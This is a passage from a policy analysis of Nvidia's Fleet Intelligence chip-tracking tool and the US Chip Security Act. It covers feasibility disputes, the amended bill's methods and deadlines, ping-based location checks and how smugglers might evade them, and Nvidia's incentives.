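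The tool, by then called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available on 11 May 2026. Nvidia released the program's source code so that customers could check what it collects (NVIDIA, 2026). The tool also uses Nvidia's attestation software to verify that a chip's firmware is intact. By December it worked on Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips but offered attestation only on Blackwell and Rubin, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Hopper, the tool therefore depends more on readings from a computer that the owner controls.

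Nvidia's tool became generally available almost exactly a year after the House bill was introduced. The lead time could be longer, since Nvidia has not said when it began work and the tool builds on software from running its own cloud. Nvidia was offering customers a location estimate seven months after the bill was introduced, although it had reportedly told Congress that location checks needed entirely new technology.

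An optional tool does little against smuggling, because smugglers will not install it. Jacobs made this point in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* and added that Nvidia could see a chip in a forbidden country but not disable it. The optional version still removed most of the engineering obstacles to a compulsory one.

### Feasible or infeasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page.

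The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that working prototypes already ran on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also said the trade groups were making a circular demand when their letter called for tests at global scale before any requirement, because nobody would have much reason to run such tests without one.

Foster gave a different account of Nvidia's own view in November 2026. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster cosponsors the bill and benefits from this account, but it is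 plausible because Nvidia was by then selling a tool with much of the capability.

According to MIT Technology Review, this private admission went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly. However, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". The two accounts conflict unless MIT Technology Review meant the bill's specific requirements, which go beyond software that a willing customer installs.

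That distinction may explain much of the dispute. Estimating the location of a cooperative customer's chips is easy, but proving the location of a chip whose owner wants to cheat is much harder. Someone at Nvidia could honestly have said "of course" to one question and "easy to spoof" to the other. But the trade association's letter called the requirements as a whole potentially infeasible, when the bill already accepted physical audits as an alternative.

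Nvidia also disputed the need for the measure. In October 2026, according to Infobae, it told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion of controlled chips was insignificant beside the computing capacity China already had. Estimates of the diversion vary widely. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, reports an Epoch AI figure of about two million advanced chips that entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. Epoch AI also cited an earlier estimate of more than 100,000 chips smuggled in 2024. The two figures probably count different things, but even 100,000 chips could equip a substantial data centre.

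### From an option to a condition of supply

In November 2026 Nvidia began using access to its chips as leverage. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia would have to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, which get Nvidia's endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Google had similarly used access to the Play Store to make phone makers accept its security requirements.

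On 30 November Nvidia announced a broader rule. Non-US "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, would have to use Fleet Intelligence so that Commerce Department auditors could verify which chips they had and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported that Nvidia would also visit customers' sites after delivery. By then, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

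The rule has large gaps, since it does not apply to American cloud companies or to foreign companies that run their own servers for their own use. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how the location check would work during an audit, according to TecnoAndroid. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no enforcement procedures or penalties. A smuggler's front company could therefore accept the rule, install the software and move the chips later, unless Nvidia notices that the software has stopped reporting and acts on it.

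Nvidia's total stock puts the figure of 100,000 chips in perspective. At the end of 2025 it was roughly 13 million H100-equivalents, and growth of 2.5 times a year would have brought it to about 30 million by the end of November 2026. If the covered chips were all H100s, their share was

100,000 / 30,000,000 ≈ 0.3%

If the chips covered by Fleet Intelligence were all Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s, they made up about 0.8% of Nvidia's computing power. Either way, the share was below 1%. The estimate of Nvidia's total computing power is rough, but the true figure would have to be at most a sixth of it for the share to reach even 5%. At this rate of growth, Nvidia adds as much computing power as all the covered chips have about every two to five days.

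The covered chips' share of the total understates their importance for smuggling, because the rule targets the places where smuggling is most likely. Malaysia imported about 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, according to the Epoch AI estimate that Fernholz cites. If all 100,000 covered chips were in Malaysia, they would equal more than a third of those imports. Nvidia has not published the chips' locations.

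### What the bill would now require

By the time Nvidia announced its rule, Congress was close to passing a weaker version of the Chip Security Act. The most detailed recent text is a June 2026 amendment to the annual defence bill, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The table compares it with the original.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
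|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the main requirement | 180 days | One year |
| Acceptable methods | Location verification | On-site audits, company attestations, ping-based checks, or other methods Commerce accepts |
| Study of further controls | Within one year, including checks on what chips compute and ways to alter smuggled chips | Within two years, mainly on protection against tampering |
| Adopting further controls | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
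| Kill switches | Not addressed by name | Nothing directs Commerce to require them |
| New circuits for location checks | Not addressed | Nothing directs Commerce to require them |
| Waiver | None | Allowed under conditions |

Of the four methods, only a ping-based check, which times a chip's replies to a trusted server, needs a feature on Nvidia's chips. An audit is a periodic visit to count the chips. An attestation here is a company's formal statement that it still has all its chips, which is weaker than the signed hardware evidence the word usually describes. An American company, or another that Commerce trusts, would make this statement after showing that it keeps secure control of its chips.

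Commerce could vary the method by country and company, perhaps accepting formal statements from large American cloud companies and using ping-based checks for riskier buyers. Companies other than the five largest American ones owned slightly under 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of that was inside the United States, where the requirement does not apply. Chip-based checks might therefore cover far less than 30% of computing power, and the bill could curb smuggling without leading to a feature that every chip uses.

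If the defence bill became law on 31 December 2026 with these deadlines, they would fall as follows.

| Step | Deadline after enactment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce reports to Congress on possible methods | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes rules | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and main requirement | 1 year | 31 December 2027 |
| First study of stronger controls | 2 years | 31 December 2028 |
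| Latest date to require those controls | 2 years after the study | About the end of 2030 |

Commerce could act before these deadlines. If the stock of Nvidia chips keeps growing 2.5 times a year, extending the deadline from 180 days to a year would let it grow by about another 60% before the requirement starts. Chips already abroad would apparently come under the rule only if somebody transferred or re-exported them.

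Commerce could also waive the requirements if three conditions all held: the requirements unduly burdened American competitiveness, they conflicted with national security, and existing export powers had failed to deal with large supplies of uncontrolled foreign chips. Commerce would have to send Congress its quantitative analysis 30 days before the waiver. The waiver addresses Nvidia's fear that customers would switch to rivals whose chips lack such checks.

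The amendment would also have Commerce recommend whether to relax export controls for chips with security mechanisms, so a working location check could open markets to Nvidia.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the House committee's version of the bill would cost the government about $12 million from 2026 to 2031, not including what chip designers and their customers would spend to comply.

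On 4 December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had approved the bill's inclusion in the final defence package. His was the last approval it needed from a lawmaker, and her sources described the changes as minimal. Both chambers still had to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland described the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, which suggests that the final text still gives companies a choice.

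### Whether the checks would work

Critics say smugglers could fake a chip's location. How easy that is depends on the method. A location based on the server's internet address is easy to fake, because the owner can route traffic through another country. A timed reply is harder to fake because signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each message has to go there and back. A reply that takes *t* milliseconds therefore proves that

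distance from the server ≤ 100 × *t* kilometres

A server in Singapore can check the location of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia by sending it a random number. If a reply signed with the chip's own key arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server, because the owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than light allows. A chip in China would need at least 15 milliseconds to reply, since no part of China is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore.

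The smuggler could still extract the chip's key and put it in a computer in Malaysia, which would reply on time. The same attack undermined Android's shared attestation keys, although here a stolen key would let the smuggler impersonate only one chip. The smuggler could also disconnect the chip and claim that it is broken or in storage. On a slow network, a chip in the right place may reply too late to prove its location. A ping-based check therefore needs servers near the customers and someone to investigate the chips that fail it.

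Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reached a similar view in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). They compared location methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and judged a ping-based system with physical inspections to be the most robust and feasible. They expected it to generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, at a price they called feasible but non-trivial. But they also found significant shortcomings that they thought the debate had neglected.

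They recommended that Commerce first let each company choose its own method, then set a standard after a trial period. They also wanted a certified third party to run the servers, because of possible conflicts of interest. Fleet Intelligence instead sends its data to a service that Nvidia runs, and Nvidia could lose a customer by reporting what it finds. The public would depend on Nvidia to notice that a chip it sold had gone missing.

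The fear of new vulnerabilities has some basis. Any program that collects data from thousands of servers is a target, and a list of where a country's AI chips are would be valuable to spies. But a chip that only signs a random number gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that accepts a remote shutdown command. Fleet Intelligence collects far more data than a location check needs because its main purpose is to help operators maintain their equipment.

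Other critics think the bill is too weak. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the audits are only "periodic". If an owner knows when inspectors are coming, it can bring chips back for the visit. She argues that visits should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. The amendment does not require surprise visits, but Commerce could include them in its rules.

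All these methods can show where a chip is but not who uses it, however well they are engineered. Chinese companies can rent chips in Malaysia without moving any of them. The Commerce Department issued a separate rule on remote access in November 2026, and Nvidia said it would apply the rule worldwide.

### Capability and incentive

Nvidia's incentives explain its conduct better than its technical limits do. It shipped the mining limit within months because scarce cards were upsetting gamers. It built a location estimate within seven months of the House bill, as part of a product that data-centre operators might want anyway. It made the tool compulsory for some customers only in November 2026, a year and a half after the bill appeared and three days before its chief executive was due to testify to senators about export controls.

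The timing suggests that political pressure mattered but does not prove it. Nvidia could not sensibly have required a tool before it worked, and the tool became generally available only in May 2026. Nvidia also faced pressure from several sources at once. American and Singaporean authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer, had diverted chips to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia may also have hoped that Commerce would accept a tool already in use instead of writing a stricter requirement.

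Nvidia lobbied against other controls too. Eastland reports that in 2025 Nvidia led a successful campaign, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American companies access to AI chips before they could be sold to China. Freedom Bunker, again relaying Semafor, reports that Nvidia also tried to weaken the conditions on sales of H200 chips to China. One proposal required sellers to vet buyers of more than a few thousand chips, and Nvidia wanted to raise that threshold to tens of thousands.

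By late 2026 Nvidia had less revenue at stake in China. It had told investors to expect no revenue from the country and had stopped selling H200 chips there, although it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. When it announced the Fleet Intelligence rule, it said that Congress, working with the administration, should limit which chips it could export and how many, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Nvidia would lose fewer customers under a rule for all chip designers than under one it imposed alone, because foreign buyers could not avoid the checks by choosing another American supplier. They could still buy Chinese chips, which the Act would not cover.
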